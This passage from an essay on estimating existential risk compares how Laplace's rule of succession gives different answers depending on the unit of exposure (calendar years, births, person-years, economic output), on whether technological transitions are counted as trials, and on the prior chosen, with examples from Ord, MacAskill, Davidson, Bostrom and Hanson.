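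The centuries before the restart can still inform that prior. Ord suggests that humanity may have survived natural dangers partly because it is resilient, and resilience would also help against dangers it creates. For example, humans have lived through large swings in climate, though mostly towards temperatures colder than today's. But if they survived mainly because large asteroids rarely hit Earth, their survival is no reason to think the risk from nuclear war is low.

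Some dangers have no clear starting point. Ord gives the example of biological weapons. He argues that if a hundred times as many people gain the ability to cause a catastrophe as have ever had it before, we can learn very little from past restraint about what will happen next. Using a start date works badly here because each past year counts either in full or not at all, even though exposure was growing throughout.

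## Choosing between calendar time, births and human activity

When exposure to a danger has grown gradually, an estimator can weight each past year by its exposure instead of looking for a start date. This amounts to changing the time unit. Measuring time in births, for example, gives a year in the Stone Age far less weight than a year today.

Davidson calls a change of trial trivial if it only divides the same quantity into finer or coarser pieces. Such a change doesn't alter the ratio of trials between any two periods. Humanity's past is 2,000 times as long as the next century whether one counts in months or decades, and with a record that long, the choice between them hardly affects the estimate. Switching from years to births, however, changes the ratio to about 9 to 1. When Davidson applied Laplace's rule to AI research since 1956, yearly trials gave a 20% chance of artificial general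 intelligence (AGI) by 2036. Other definitions of a trial gave chances from 14% to 71%, and the highest came from counting researcher-years.

### The clock on which the hazard is constant

Suppose a driver has driven 1,000 miles a year for twenty years without an accident and plans to drive 10,000 miles next year. If we count in years, the time-invariant rule puts the chance of an accident next year at 1/(20 + 1), or about 5%. If we count in miles, it gives 10,000/(20,000 + 10,000), or about 33%. Miles are the better unit here because each mile carries roughly the same risk. Years are better for estimating the risk that lightning strikes the driver's house, because that risk doesn't depend on how far the driver travels.

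The right clock is therefore the one on which the hazard is constant. To put this in symbols, suppose that the hazard rate in any year is λ × w, where w is the exposure in that year, such as the number of births, and λ is an unknown constant. The chance of surviving a total exposure of W is then e^(−λW). This is the formula for a constant rate over T years, with W in place of T, so a flat prior over λ leads to the same rule as before. If the coming period adds an exposure of V,

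risk in the coming period = V/(W + V)

The estimated risk is the coming period's exposure divided by the total of past and coming exposure. In calendar time, the risk over the next 100 years is 100/200,100, or 1 in 2,001. If exposure is counted in births, the rule assumes that a birth 100,000 years ago was as likely to cause human extinction as a birth today.

### Counting people instead of centuries

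The case for counting people came up in a 2019 exchange between Ord and the philosopher William MacAskill. That year MacAskill posted online an early version of *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (MacAskill 2020), which argues that people alive today are unlikely to be among the most influential who will ever live. Ord's reply started an argument about priors. They were discussing pivotal events, meaning events that settle the long-run future, such as extinction or one group permanently locking in its values.

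Ord began with Laplace's rule and 2,000 centuries, which gave about a 1 in 2,000 chance of a pivotal event in the present century. He then recommended measuring time by completed lifetimes instead. He wrote that about a twentieth of all people who had ever lived were alive at the time, so the next century was more like 1/20 of human history than 1/2,000. This raised the probability to 1 in 20. The Jeffreys prior, which he prefers, halves both probabilities. Another participant gave 1/7 to 1/14 for person-years, the total time that people have spent alive.

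MacAskill agreed that there was a strong case for counting people, and his published version does so. But it compares people alive today with everyone who will ever live, past, present and future. If there are a trillion trillion people to come, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion. Ord objected that setting priors this way would also imply, implausibly, that extinction in the next century is almost impossible. The objection seems right for extinction, since nobody can set the number of future people without assuming something about when humanity ends.

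One of MacAskill's objections to Laplace's rule shows how much the choice of event matters. If there will only ever be three people and each applies the rule to being the most influential, their chances are 1/2, 1/2 × 1/3 and 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4. These add up to 3/4, although one of the three must be the most influential. The same total is not a problem when the event is extinction, because the remaining 1/4 is the probability that humanity survives all three trials.

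### Recomputing the figures for births and person-years

Ord's 1/20 was a rough figure. With the total of about 100 billion people that he gave elsewhere in the exchange, the 7.7 billion alive in 2019 were nearer 1/13. It also compares people already alive with the past, whereas the rule needs the births still to come. Demographers estimate that about 117 billion people have been born so far, and around 130 million more are born each year. At that rate the next century will add 13 billion, and the risk is

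13/(117 + 13) = 10%

Falling birth rates would lower the risk somewhat. MacAskill assumes that a population a tenth the size of today's would add a billion people per century, which implies 10 billion at the present size and a risk of 8%.

Counting person-years gives a much higher estimate. For a different purpose, Davidson weighted past years by population and found that the period from 5000 BC to 1956 was equivalent to 168 years at the average population of 1956 to 2020. That average was about 5 billion, which gives about 0.84 trillion person-years. The years since 1956 add almost 0.4 trillion, and earlier prehistory adds about 0.2 trillion if a million people were alive at any one time. The total is about 1.4 trillion, though higher estimates of ancient populations bring it close to 2 trillion. A century with 10 billion people would add 1 trillion, so the risk for that century is between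 33% and 42%.

The 1/7 in the 2019 discussion was lower, apparently because it also compared people already alive with the past. Eight billion people with an average age in the early thirties have together lived about a quarter of a trillion years, roughly a seventh of the total. Person-years give a higher risk than births because most people in the past died young, many of them as infants. The totals above imply an average life of 12 to 17 years, while a baby born today can expect to live past 70.

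Measuring time in births instead of calendar time also loosens the bounds that need no prior. At a relative likelihood of 1 in 10, the upper bound on extinction risk was 1 in 870 per century using calendar time. Using births, it is 2.303/117 billion, or 1 in 51 billion per birth. Over 13 billion births, this gives an upper bound of 23%, about 200 times the calendar-time bound for a century.

### Whether births settle the start date

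MacAskill also objected that the rule's answer depends on an arbitrary start date, which could be anywhere from the first mammals to the information age. When another participant raised the same worry, Ord conceded that a fuzzy starting point is a problem for the rule. But he pointed out that the number of people who have ever lived varies much less with the start date, because populations were very small for a long time.

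The table uses rough demographic reconstructions to test this. The total for the genus *Homo* includes 9 billion births before *Homo sapiens*, based on an assumed 5,000 births a year.

| Start of the record | Risk in the next century, calendar years | Births since then | Risk in the next century, births |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genus *Homo* | 1 in 20,001 | 126 billion | 9% |
| *Homo sapiens* | 1 in 2,001 | 117 billion | 10% |
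| Farming, 10,000 years ago | 1 in 101 | 108 billion | 11% |
| AD 1 | 5% | 62 billion | 17% |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | 55% | 10 billion | 57% |

Ord is right about the early dates. Moving the start from the genus *Homo* to farming raises the calendar estimate almost 200-fold, but raises the births estimate only from 9% to 11%. Uncertainty about how many people were born in prehistory matters more than the start date. If the total were only 60 billion, as in some older estimates, the risk would be 18%. Counting births helps much less with recent start dates, which are the ones in dispute for dangers that humans have created. Starting in 1945 still gives a far higher figure than starting with the species.

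### A different argument for counting births

Gott also counts births, but his reason concerns when people observe humanity rather than what causes extinction. Bostrom (2002) explains in *The Doomsday Argument* that Gott's assumption that people observe humanity at a random point does not fit calendar time, because a random person is more likely to live when the population is large. Only a "population clock" that ticks once per birth makes every point equally likely.

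If time is measured in births, humanity has an even chance of producing at least as many more people as it has already. There have been 117 billion births so far and there are now 130 million a year, so the median estimate of humanity's remaining time is 900 years, compared with 200,000 if time is measured in calendar years.

Bostrom objects, much as Caves does, that Gott leaves out everything else people know. The objection also applies to the choice of time unit, because people know that asteroids strike regardless of how many babies are born. Bostrom prefers the version by the philosopher John Leslie, which starts from a prior over the total number of humans. Suppose the prior gives a 5% probability to a total of 200 billion and 95% to 200 trillion. Being roughly the 60 billionth human is a thousand times more probable under the smaller total, so learning this raises the smaller total's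 probability to 98%. Bostrom suspects that even this version fails. Someone who looks for the time unit in which the hazard is constant does not need Leslie's argument, but to choose births they have to explain why each birth should add to the risk of extinction.

### Measuring exposure by economic activity

If human activity creates the danger, a clock based on economic output may seem a better choice. Suppose, as a simplification, that world output has always grown by 3% a year and will continue to do so. All past output then adds up to about 34 times this year's, and the next hundred years will produce about 626 times this year's. The risk is

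626/(34 + 626) = 95%

The exact history of past growth hardly matters. If past output were twice as large, the risk would still be 90%. Even if growth stopped today, output over the next century would be three times that of the entire past, and the risk would be 75%.

If time is measured by economic output, and output grows steadily at 3% a year, surviving longer doesn't lower the estimated annual risk. Each year adds 3% to all previous output, so the estimated risk for that year is always 3/103, or 2.9%. Total past output doubles whenever the economy does, so the estimated chance of extinction during each doubling is always 50%.

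This result assumes that each dollar of output is equally dangerous. An alternative is to count percentage increases, so that growth from $1 billion to $2 billion adds as much exposure as growth from $50 trillion to $100 trillion. Davidson chose this approach for AI research. His uncertainty about the effort required for AGI spanned several orders of magnitude, and he thought that each 1% increase in effort might bring a similar amount of progress. If effort grows at a steady rate, every year counts equally, as it does with calendar time. A year counts for more only when growth speeds up.

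Davidson also used percentage growth to weight the years before 1956. With this weighting, the nearly 7,000 years from 5000 BC to 1956 count as 220 years at the average growth rate since then. The 70 years since 1956 bring the total to 290, and another century at the same rate would add 100. Applied to extinction, these weights give a risk of 100/390, or 26%, for that century, compared with 1.4% if every calendar year since 5000 BC counts equally.

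| Clock | Past exposure, as years at today's rate | Risk in the next century |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 200,000 | 1 in 2,001 |
| Births | 900 | 10% |
| Percentage growth in output, since 5000 BC | 290 | 26% |
| Person-years | 170 to 240 | 33–42% |
| Total output, growing 3% a year | 34 | 95% |

All these estimates use the same 200,000 years of survival and a uniform prior. They differ mainly in how long a record that survival provides, shown in the middle column. If the time unit is one that has recently sped up, such as births or human activity, 200,000 years amounts to a short record at today's rate, and the estimate depends more on the prior.

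### How much the clock changed a forecast of AGI

Davidson's 2021 forecast of AGI shows how the choice of trial affects the estimate under a more careful prior, which gave AGI only a 1 in 300 chance of being developed in the first year of research. His central estimates for AGI by 2036 were 4% with calendar years as trials, 8% with researcher-years and 15% with compute, the amount of calculation used to train an AI system. These estimates are useful now as a precedent for the method, not as a current forecast.

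The researcher-year estimate is higher because Davidson assumed that the AI workforce was growing by 11% a year, and a faster-growing field gets through more trials in the same time. He set the prior so that a field growing at 4.3% a year, as American research as a whole had, would get the calendar-year estimate. The computing-power estimate rises to 15%, partly because computing power was growing faster still and partly because Davidson gave half the weight to a much later start date. After he allowed for other priors, that estimate fell to 13%.

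The estimates for the three clocks differ by less than a factor of four. They would differ more with a uniform prior, because its initial probability is so high that the number of failed trials largely determines the answer. By contrast, with a first-year probability of 1 in 300, 64 years of failure only reduce the yearly chance to 1 in 364.

### Matching hazards to clocks

The risk of extinction from an asteroid impact should be estimated using calendar time. Measuring time in births would raise the estimate to 10%, which is absurd because more births don't mean more asteroids. Even calendar time may overstate the risk, since the chance that an impact kills everyone can change even if the frequency of impacts does not. MacAskill points out that people in 1600 did not know about asteroid collisions or supervolcanic eruptions and could have done nothing about them. People today can at least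 look for dangerous asteroids.

It is less clear which time unit suits pandemics. Each living person gives pathogens another chance to cross over from animals, so the number of outbreaks could plausibly be proportional to person-years. But a pandemic causes extinction only if it leaves too few survivors to continue the species, and a larger population lives in more places, some of them isolated, which may make enough survivors more likely. If doubling the population doubles the number of outbreaks but halves the chance that each one causes extinction, the hazard per year stays the same and calendar time is the right unit. The 33–42% figure from person-years assumes that a larger population offers no such protection.

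Engineered threats do not fit the births clock either. A billion births among hunter-gatherers created no chance of an engineered pathogen, because nobody knew how to make one. The risk depends on how many people have the knowledge and equipment to cause a disaster. Research effort probably tracks this better than total output, most of which goes on things like food and housing. For AI, computing power is another possible measure.

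Even a good measure of human activity may fail as a time unit if activity becomes safer. MacAskill describes a "Time of Perils" view, in which new technology has made the present unusually dangerous, but the danger will fall once humanity becomes wiser or spreads to other planets. If so, the hazard per unit of research rises and then falls, so measuring time by research effort does not give a constant hazard.

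### Whether survival can show which clock is right

A record with no extinctions gives almost no evidence about whether extinction risk accumulates with calendar time, births or human activity. Suppose that the hazard is either 1 in 10 million per year or 1 in 6 trillion per birth. Humanity's chance of surviving until now is 98% in both cases, so its survival is not evidence for one over the other. Yet the risk for the next century is 1 in 100,000 in the first case and about 1 in 460 in the second. Several extinctions with known dates would help, because we could check whether they cluster in populous periods.

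Comparing the clocks under the uniform prior does not help to choose between them, because the result depends on the unit. This is true even though the unit barely affects the forecast on either clock. Under this prior, the probability of surviving 2,000 centuries is 1/2,001. If each trial is a billion births, the probability of surviving 117 trials is 1/118, which favours births by 17 to 1. If each trial is a single birth, the same prior favours centuries by 58 million to 1.

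Davidson avoided this problem by basing each clock's prior on the same judgement about how hard AGI would be to develop. He put half the weight on a calendar-year rule and half on an alternative based on researcher-years or compute, then updated both on the absence of AGI by 2020. The alternative's final weight was between 23% and 55%, depending on which one he used, so the update shifted the odds between the two rules by at most little more than a factor of three.

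Averaging over several clocks leaves most of the problem unsolved, because the estimate still depends on how they are weighted. Giving the output clock a weight of 10% and the calendar clock 90% produces a risk of about 9.5% for the next century, nearly all of it from the output clock. Doubling the output clock's weight to 20% would roughly double the estimate, and humanity's survival offers little reason to prefer either weight.

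Smaller disasters are better evidence for choosing a time unit than humanity's survival is, because people survive them and they can be dated. Geologists can date craters, and historians can check whether epidemics became more frequent as populations grew. Such records can help identify the right time unit for impacts or outbreaks, but they don't show how the chance of a disaster killing everyone has changed. For engineered pathogens there is hardly any record, so the choice of unit has to rest on an argument about how the danger arises.

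## Counting technological transitions as trials

If new technology creates the danger, humanity was hardly exposed to it for most of its past. Stone tools changed very little for tens of thousands of years at a time, and a millennium without new inventions gave humanity no chance to invent something fatal. An estimator who takes this view can treat each invention, or each great wave of inventions, as a trial. Measuring time by research effort is based on a similar idea, but it spreads the danger evenly over the work, while counting transitions concentrates the danger at the points where the work produces something new.

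### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. Each ball is an idea, discovery or invention. White balls are beneficial, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed blessings. A black ball is a technology that, invariably or by default, destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody seems to have drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent anything.

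The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Bostrom leaves open whether this is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He counts a catastrophe as devastation if it kills at least 15% of the world's population or cuts world output by more than half for over a decade, which is well short of extinction. He also defines a stricter version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophes, which include extinction.

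No invention has yet killed at least 15% of people, let alone everyone, so the rule of succession gives both outcomes the same probability. Killing everyone must be less likely, since it is a special case of killing at least 15%. An estimator can account for this difference only through the prior.

Bostrom does not calculate the chance of a black ball, but the rule can be applied to his urn. Suppose it holds N balls, and every possible number of black ones is equally likely beforehand. The rule then applies whatever the size of the urn. After n safe draws, emptying it takes N − n more, so putting m = N − n into (n + 1)/(n + m + 1), the rule's chance of surviving m more trials, gives:

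probability that no black ball is left = (n + 1)/(N + 1)

After 24 safe draws from an urn of 1,000 balls, the probability that the urn contains no black ball is 25/1,001, or 2.5%. An estimator would then be 97.5% confident that it contains one, but would put the risk of drawing one next at only 1 in 26. The two figures are compatible because a black ball may not be drawn for a long time. The 97.5% comes mostly from the prior, since under the same assumptions the estimator was already 99.9% confident before the first draw that at least one ball was black.

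### How many transitions humanity has survived

The shortest counts come from studies of economic growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson models world output since two million BC as three successive growth modes, which he calls hunting, farming and industry. In his preferred model, output doubled every 224,000 years under hunting and every 909 years under farming, and now doubles every 6.3 years under industry. Humanity has therefore been through two transitions, first to farming and then to industry.

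The same paper supports other counts. Hanson also writes of "at least three dramatic transitions", apparently including the one from the slow growth of animal brains to the spread of human hunters. An alternative model that fits the data almost as well adds a growth mode that begins to dominate in 1730, bringing the total to four. His preferred model, however, dates the industrial transition to 2020, when the new mode's contribution to output overtakes the old one's. By that dating, only farming had fully arrived when he wrote. *A note on historical economic growth* raises the possibility that modern growth resulted from continuous acceleration rather than a new mode, in which case there may be no separate transitions to count.

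A longer list comes from the study of general-purpose technologies, which are used across much of the economy and make many further inventions possible. In *Economic Transformations*, Lipsey, Carlaw and Bekar (2005) argue that technological revolutions have driven the West's growth over the last 10,000 years. Summaries of the book list 24 general-purpose technologies, from the domestication of plants to nanotechnology, including writing, printing, the steam engine and electricity.

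This count is also disputed. In *General Purpose Technologies in Theory, Application and Controversy*, Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey list six characteristics that identify a general purpose technology, including a wide range of applications and a lack of close substitutes. They accept that these technologies differ from others by degree. They report that some scholars recognise only two or three since the Industrial Revolution (steam, electricity and, less certainly, information technology), while others see a handful in every historical period.

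Counting patents comes closer to Bostrom's idea that every invention is a draw from an urn. The United States alone has granted about 12 million. That count is still far too low, because his definition of technology also includes scientific ideas, institutions and ideologies.

The table gives the risk at the next trial under the uniform prior, 1/(n + 2), and under the Jeffreys prior, 1/(2n + 2).

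| What counts as a trial | Trials survived | Risk at the next trial, uniform prior | Risk at the next trial, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions, farming only | 1 | 1 in 3 | 1 in 4 |
| Growth transitions, farming and industry | 2 | 1 in 4 | 1 in 6 |
| Growth transitions, Hanson's widest count | 4 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 10 |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 1 in 26 | 1 in 50 |
| American patents | 12 million | 1 in 12 million | 1 in 24 million |

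### What two survivals can show

Surviving two transitions is weak evidence of whether the extinction risk per transition is high or low. If each transition carries a 10% risk, humanity had an 81% chance of surviving both. If each carries a 0.1% risk, the chance was 99.8%. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of only 55%. After 24 survived transitions, they would give it 92%.

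The estimate of 1 in 4 is the average of a very wide distribution. Under the uniform prior, the probability that the risk per transition exceeds x is (1 − x)³ after two survivals. This leaves a 5% chance that the risk is below 1.7% and a 5% chance that it is above 63%. With 24 survivals, the exponent rises from 3 to 25, and these 5% limits become 0.2% and 11%.

Borderline cases also matter more when the count is small. Adding two transitions to Hanson's two lowers the estimate under a uniform prior from 1 in 4 to 1 in 6, and removing Hanson's two raises it to 1 in 2, the estimate from the prior alone. Adding two technologies to the list of 24 lowers the estimate only from 1 in 26 to 1 in 28.

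### Lists made to explain growth

Economists drew up these lists to explain growth, and none of Bekar and colleagues' six characteristics concerns danger. The 24 technologies include lean production, a way of running factories with less waste, but not nuclear weapons, which Hanson's growth modes also leave out. Using either list as a record of dangers survived would therefore mean counting a management method or the spread of crops while omitting the invention that most obviously could have caused a catastrophe.

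Bekar and colleagues respond to the complaint that their category has no sharp boundary by pointing out that economists contrast capital-intensive with labour-intensive industries, even though real industries vary continuously between the two. This is a good defence of a concept in growth theory, where the aim is to study typical cases. It is less help to someone estimating extinction risk, who has to count the cases and needs them to be dangerous ones.

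The obvious fix is to count only the technologies that could have killed everyone. If four of the 24 qualified, the uniform prior would give a risk of 1 in 6 for the next technology of that kind. But the estimator would have to choose the four without being influenced by how harmless they turned out to be, which is difficult because an invention that people have lived with for a century looks safer than it did when it was new. Bostrom's example is the first nuclear test, in 1945. Three years earlier, the physicist Edward Teller had worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a runaway reaction in the air or the sea. His colleagues calculated that it would not, and they were right. In 1954, however, the designers of another American test predicted a yield of 6 megatons, or 8 at most, and got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. Bostrom thinks it was lucky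 that the mistake was in the yield calculation and not the earlier one.

### Whether farming and AI are exchangeable

The rule requires the next transition to be exchangeable with the earlier ones. If the next one is advanced AI, anyone using the rule has to assume that swapping AI and farming in the sequence would not change the expected risk from either.

Humanity's survival of the transition to farming is weak evidence that it would survive a technology that could reach every continent within a few years. According to Hanson, farming populations seem to have grown alongside hunters for several millennia before farming came to dominate the world economy. People took up farming at different times in different places, and if it had ruined everyone who tried it, hunters elsewhere would have survived. Farming therefore never put the species in much danger.

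Bostrom says that the simple urn is unrealistic and suggests several changes. He uses them to discuss whether people can speed up protective technologies and delay dangerous ones, but they also undermine exchangeability. In one version, the balls have textures that are correlated with their colours, so people can learn something about a ball before they draw it, and the count of past draws is no longer the only evidence. In another, strings connect some of the balls, so drawing one pulls out others. The computer and the Internet are separate entries among the 24 general-purpose technologies, but the Internet was hardly an independent draw.

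His third change is to make the urn a tube, because some technologies have to come before others. This order matters a great deal if more powerful technologies are more dangerous, but not if black balls are equally common throughout the tube. Suppose that each growth transition is ten times as dangerous as the one before. If the next transition carries a 50% risk of extinction, the transition to industry carried a 5% risk and the transition to farming 0.5%, so humanity had a 95% chance of surviving both. If the next carries a 1% risk, that chance was 99.9%. Because humanity was almost as likely to survive in the first case as in the second, its survival is almost no evidence about how dangerous the next transition is.

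The best reply is that the ability to cope with danger grows as well. Richer societies can monitor diseases and store food, and Bostrom allows that civilisation may be getting better at handling black balls. If protection grew as fast as destructive power, the risk per transition might stay roughly constant, and exchangeability would be a fair approximation. Nuclear weapons count against this, because more than eighty years after their invention nobody has a reliable defence against a large attack, and Bostrom suggests none may be possible.

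The estimate also depends on whose survival is counted. Bostrom notes that European ships and weapons could be regarded as a black ball for many indigenous peoples of the Americas and Australia, and that the superior technology of *Homo sapiens* probably contributed to the extinction of the Neanderthals and the Denisovans. If each archaic human population's encounter with *Homo sapiens* counts as a trial, those two cases alone give a risk of (2 + 1)/(2 + 2), or 3 in 4. This figure is no more reliable than the others, since the two cases were chosen because they ended in extinction. But humanity's record of surviving new technology is unbroken partly because the people counting descend mainly from the populations that had the technology.

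### The trials behind arguments about AI

Someone who argues that AI will be safe because electricity and the printing press were safe is counting general-purpose technologies. Even if we accept this comparison, the estimated risk from AI is 1 in 26, or about 4%, which is still substantial. Treating AI as the start of a new growth mode gives 1 in 4. The estimates differ by a factor of 6.5 only because the estimator has compared AI with different things.

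Hanson uses past transitions to forecast growth, so they are trials only in a loose sense. He mentions computers that replace most human labour as a possible source of the next growth mode, but he does not estimate the risk of extinction. Harling's toy model does concern extinction, and it counts each discovery of a technology as a trial.

Bostrom's trial is any act of invention, which he compares to drawing a ball from an urn, but his argument about AI does not rely on the number of draws. In a note, he suggests that a race to develop machine superintelligence could force the leading developer to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to a rival willing to take greater risks. This argument depends on the incentives surrounding this particular technology, so it would be just as strong however many earlier transitions humanity had survived.

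### When a transition has been survived

A transition counts as a trial survived only once its danger has passed, and it is hard to say when that is. In Bostrom's account, a vulnerability opens when someone discovers the dangerous technology. It closes when protection becomes good enough and cheap enough, or when people lose the ability to use the technology. If neither happens, the world stays vulnerable permanently.

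By this standard, humanity's 81 years with nuclear weapons are an unfinished trial. Statisticians call such a trial censored, meaning that observation stopped before the outcome was known, and count only the exposure so far. Suppose the danger from nuclear weapons will last 400 years and is spread evenly over them. Humanity has then survived about a fifth of a trial. Added to farming and industry, this makes 2.2 trials, and the uniform prior gives a 1/(2.2 + 2), or 24%, chance of extinction in the next full trial. Counting nuclear weapons as fully survived would give 20%. The correction is small, but it depends on how long the danger will last, which nobody knows. If the danger is permanent, no number of years completes the trial, so it makes more sense to estimate a hazard rate per year.

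The list of 24 includes biotechnology, the computer, the Internet and nanotechnology, although people are still discovering what these technologies can do. Removing all four as unfinished leaves 20 trials and raises the estimate from a uniform prior only from 1 in 26 to 1 in 22. Start dates are also vague. Bekar and colleagues write that the electronic computer was clearly not a general-purpose technology in 1950 and clearly was one by 1990, but that when it became one is debatable.

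A count of survivals also treats a narrow escape the same as a safe passage. Bostrom cites an estimate, based on a set of near misses, that the United States and the Soviet Union had less than an even chance of avoiding nuclear war. Other scholars think the probability of war was always very low. This disagreement matters far more to an estimate of nuclear risk than whether the record contains two transitions or three, but the rule of succession counts the survival as one trial whichever side is right.

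### From a transition to a century

To compare these figures with the risks per century in earlier sections, an estimator has to forecast how many transitions the next century will bring. The simplest method is to multiply:

risk per century ≈ risk per transition × expected number of transitions

With a risk of 1 in 4 per transition and an even chance of a single transition in the coming century, the risk is about 12.5%. If several transitions are possible, multiplication overstates the risk, as it does when converting yearly risks to a century. For exactly m transitions the rule gives m/(n + m + 1). After two past survivals this is 25% for one further transition, 40% for two and 50% for three. Suppose that the century has a 30% chance of no transition, a 40% chance of one and a 30% chance of two. The expected number is one, so multiplication gives 25%, but the correct figure is

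0.4 × 25% + 0.3 × 40% = 22%

Hanson's model shows how uncertain the number of transitions is. To date the next one, he assumes that the industrial mode will last for as many doublings as an earlier mode did. One way of counting the doublings gives 2067, 2075 or 2120, depending on which earlier mode he uses. Another gives 1976, 1996 or 2072, the first two of which had already passed when he revised the paper in 2000. When he tested the model on data up to 1900, it placed the industrial transition around 2060 instead of 2020. In a later version, Hanson concludes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within the next century. If one arrives, others could soon follow. Even a mode in which output took two years to double would last only forty years if it ran for twenty doublings.

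The number of general-purpose technologies to expect in the next century depends on which part of the past the estimator extrapolates. There have been 24 in about 11,000 years, or roughly one every 460 years, which gives an extinction risk of 0.8% for the next century. But seven of the 24 date from the twentieth century, and seven more in the next century would bring the risk to 7/(24 + 7 + 1), or 22%. For patents, the United States now grants more than 300,000 a year, so a century at that rate would add at least 30 million to the existing 12 million.

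| What counts as a trial | Trials survived | Trials in the next century | Risk in the next century, uniform prior | Risk in the next century, Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth transitions | 2 | 1 | 25% | 17% |
| General-purpose technologies | 24 | 7 | 22% | 12% |
| American patents | 12 million | 30 million | 71% | 47% |

Counting patents as trials gives a negligible risk per trial but the highest risk per century. A long record lowers the estimate only if it is long compared with the number of trials still to come, and at current rates most of the patents the United States will have granted by 2126 are in the future. The 71% estimate is not a credible forecast, because nearly all patents cover improvements that could not cause large-scale harm, and the count leaves out everything invented before the United States began granting patents in 1790. It does show that the estimated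 risk per century can remain high even when technology is divided into millions of small trials.

Counting growth transitions and counting general-purpose technologies give similar extinction risks per century, although the risks per trial differ by a factor of 6.5. This similarity depends on forecasting one transition and seven technologies in the next century. Given the same record of two growth transitions and the same uniform prior, someone who expects no new growth mode in the next century would estimate the century's risk at zero, while someone who expects three would estimate it at 50%.

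## Standard priors for an event that has never happened

Laplace's uniform prior adds one imaginary extinction to a record that contains none. Statisticians have proposed other priors for people who initially know nothing about a probability, and several differ from Laplace's mainly in adding only a fraction of an extinction, or none. How much this matters depends on the length of the record, which is long if each of humanity's 2,000 centuries counts as a trial and very short if the trials are its two transitions to new modes of economic growth, farming and industry.

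### Fractions of a virtual success

Suppose the hazard rate λ is constant, as in the time-invariant rule, and the prior density is proportional to λ^(a−1) for some positive number a. After T years of survival, the posterior is proportional to λ^(a−1) × e^(−λT), which statisticians call a Gamma distribution with shape a. Averaging the chance of surviving another t years over this posterior gives

chance of surviving the next t years = (T/(T + t))^a

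If the record of *T* years is much longer than the forecast of *t* years, the risk is close to *a* × *t*/*T*. A record with *a* real extinctions in *T* years would have the same frequency, so *a* is the number of virtual successes.

When the trials are separate events, such as transitions, the matching prior is a Beta distribution, which adds *a* virtual extinctions and *b* virtual survivals. After *n* survivals, the risk at the next trial is *a*/(*n* + *a* + *b*). The uniform prior sets both *a* and *b* to 1, and the Jeffreys prior sets both to 1/2.

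- Uniform: 1/2,002 for the next century and 1/4 for the next transition.
- Jeffreys: 1/4,002 for the next century and 1/6 for the next transition.

*Chi-square Intervals for a Poisson Parameter* (2011) compares three rate priors that might count as free of subjective influence, those with a equal to 1, 1/2 and 0. For an event that has never happened, a longer record does not reduce the relative difference between their estimates. After 20,000 centuries of survival, the uniform and Jeffreys estimates would be 1 in 20,002 and 1 in 40,002, still a factor of two apart. If the event had happened ten times in 2,000 centuries, they would differ by less than 5%, because the two priors differ by the equivalent of only half an event, which is small compared with ten observed events.

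### The case for half a virtual success

The British geophysicist Harold Jeffreys wanted a prior that would not depend on how someone describes the unknown quantity. An astronomer can describe a meteor shower by its rate or by the average time between meteors. *Estimating meteor rates using Bayesian inference* (2011) recommends the Jeffreys prior because it leads to the same conclusions either way.

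Jeffreys's prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the data would, on average, distinguish one value of the unknown from nearby values. For a count of events over a fixed period, the Fisher information about the rate λ is proportional to 1/λ, so the prior is proportional to 1/√λ and a is 1/2. Applying the same rule to the average waiting time, μ = 1/λ, gives a density proportional to μ^(−3/2), which becomes proportional to 1/√λ after a change of variables from μ to λ.

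The drawback of the Jeffreys prior is that it depends on how people collect the data. *Confidence intervals for the Poisson distribution* (2025) considers a count that includes both the events of interest and a known background of other events. The Jeffreys prior for the rate of interest changes with the background, which the paper takes as a sign that the prior is "not really capturing a degree-of-belief". That seems right, since background noise in a detector is not evidence about how common the signal is.

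The same problem affects extinction. If an observer plans to wait for the first extinction, however long it takes, the recipe gives a prior proportional to 1/λ, with no virtual success. Humanity's record doesn't exactly fit either this plan or a fixed period, because an extinction would have ended the record and none has happened yet. For a record that stops at extinction or at 200,000 years, whichever comes first, the recipe gives a risk of about 1 in 4,800 for the next century. That is close to 1 in 4,002, but the shape of the prior changes with the length of the record, which is odd because a prior is supposed to precede the record.

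### No virtual success

The Haldane prior, named after the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane, sets both a and b to 0. It adds nothing to the data, so its estimate is the observed frequency, which is zero for both records.

Bernard (2006), in *The Imprecise Dirichlet Model*, checks the standard priors against a list of desirable principles and finds that Haldane's satisfies most of them. One principle is that the answer should not depend on how finely someone divides the outcomes. Suppose an estimator splits extinction into extinction by war and extinction by disease, and applies the uniform prior to these two outcomes and survival. Each outcome gets its own virtual observation, so the total risk of extinction rises from 1/(n + 2) to 2/(n + 3). That doubles the estimate for the next century to about 1 in 1,000 and raises the estimate for the next transition from 25% to 40%. Haldane's prior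 gives zero however the estimator divides extinction.

The Haldane prior gives an extinction risk of zero even after a single survived century. Bernard calls it "too data-glued" because one observation is enough to produce certainty. Strictly speaking, it gives no estimate in this case, since both the prior and the posterior are improper.

The corresponding prior for a rate is the 1/λ prior of Sevilla and Erdil. They required the density to keep exactly the same form when the unit of time changes, which is stricter than a forecaster needs. Switching from years to centuries multiplies any density of the form λ^(a−1) by a constant, which cancels when the posterior is normalised. The risk therefore depends only on the ratio t/T for any given a. For example, a tenth of a virtual success (a = 0.1) gives a risk of about 1 in 20,000 for the next century in any unit. Independence from units is a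 reason to choose a prior from this family, but it does not favour any particular value of a.

### A floor under the hazard rate

To get an answer from the 1/λ prior without adding a virtual success, an estimator can cut it off at a minimum hazard rate, as in the earthquake example. The result is called the log-uniform prior because it is even over the logarithm of the rate. For a floor of ε per year that is low compared with 1/T, the average hazard rate after T years of survival is approximately

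1/(T × (ln(1/(εT)) − 0.577))

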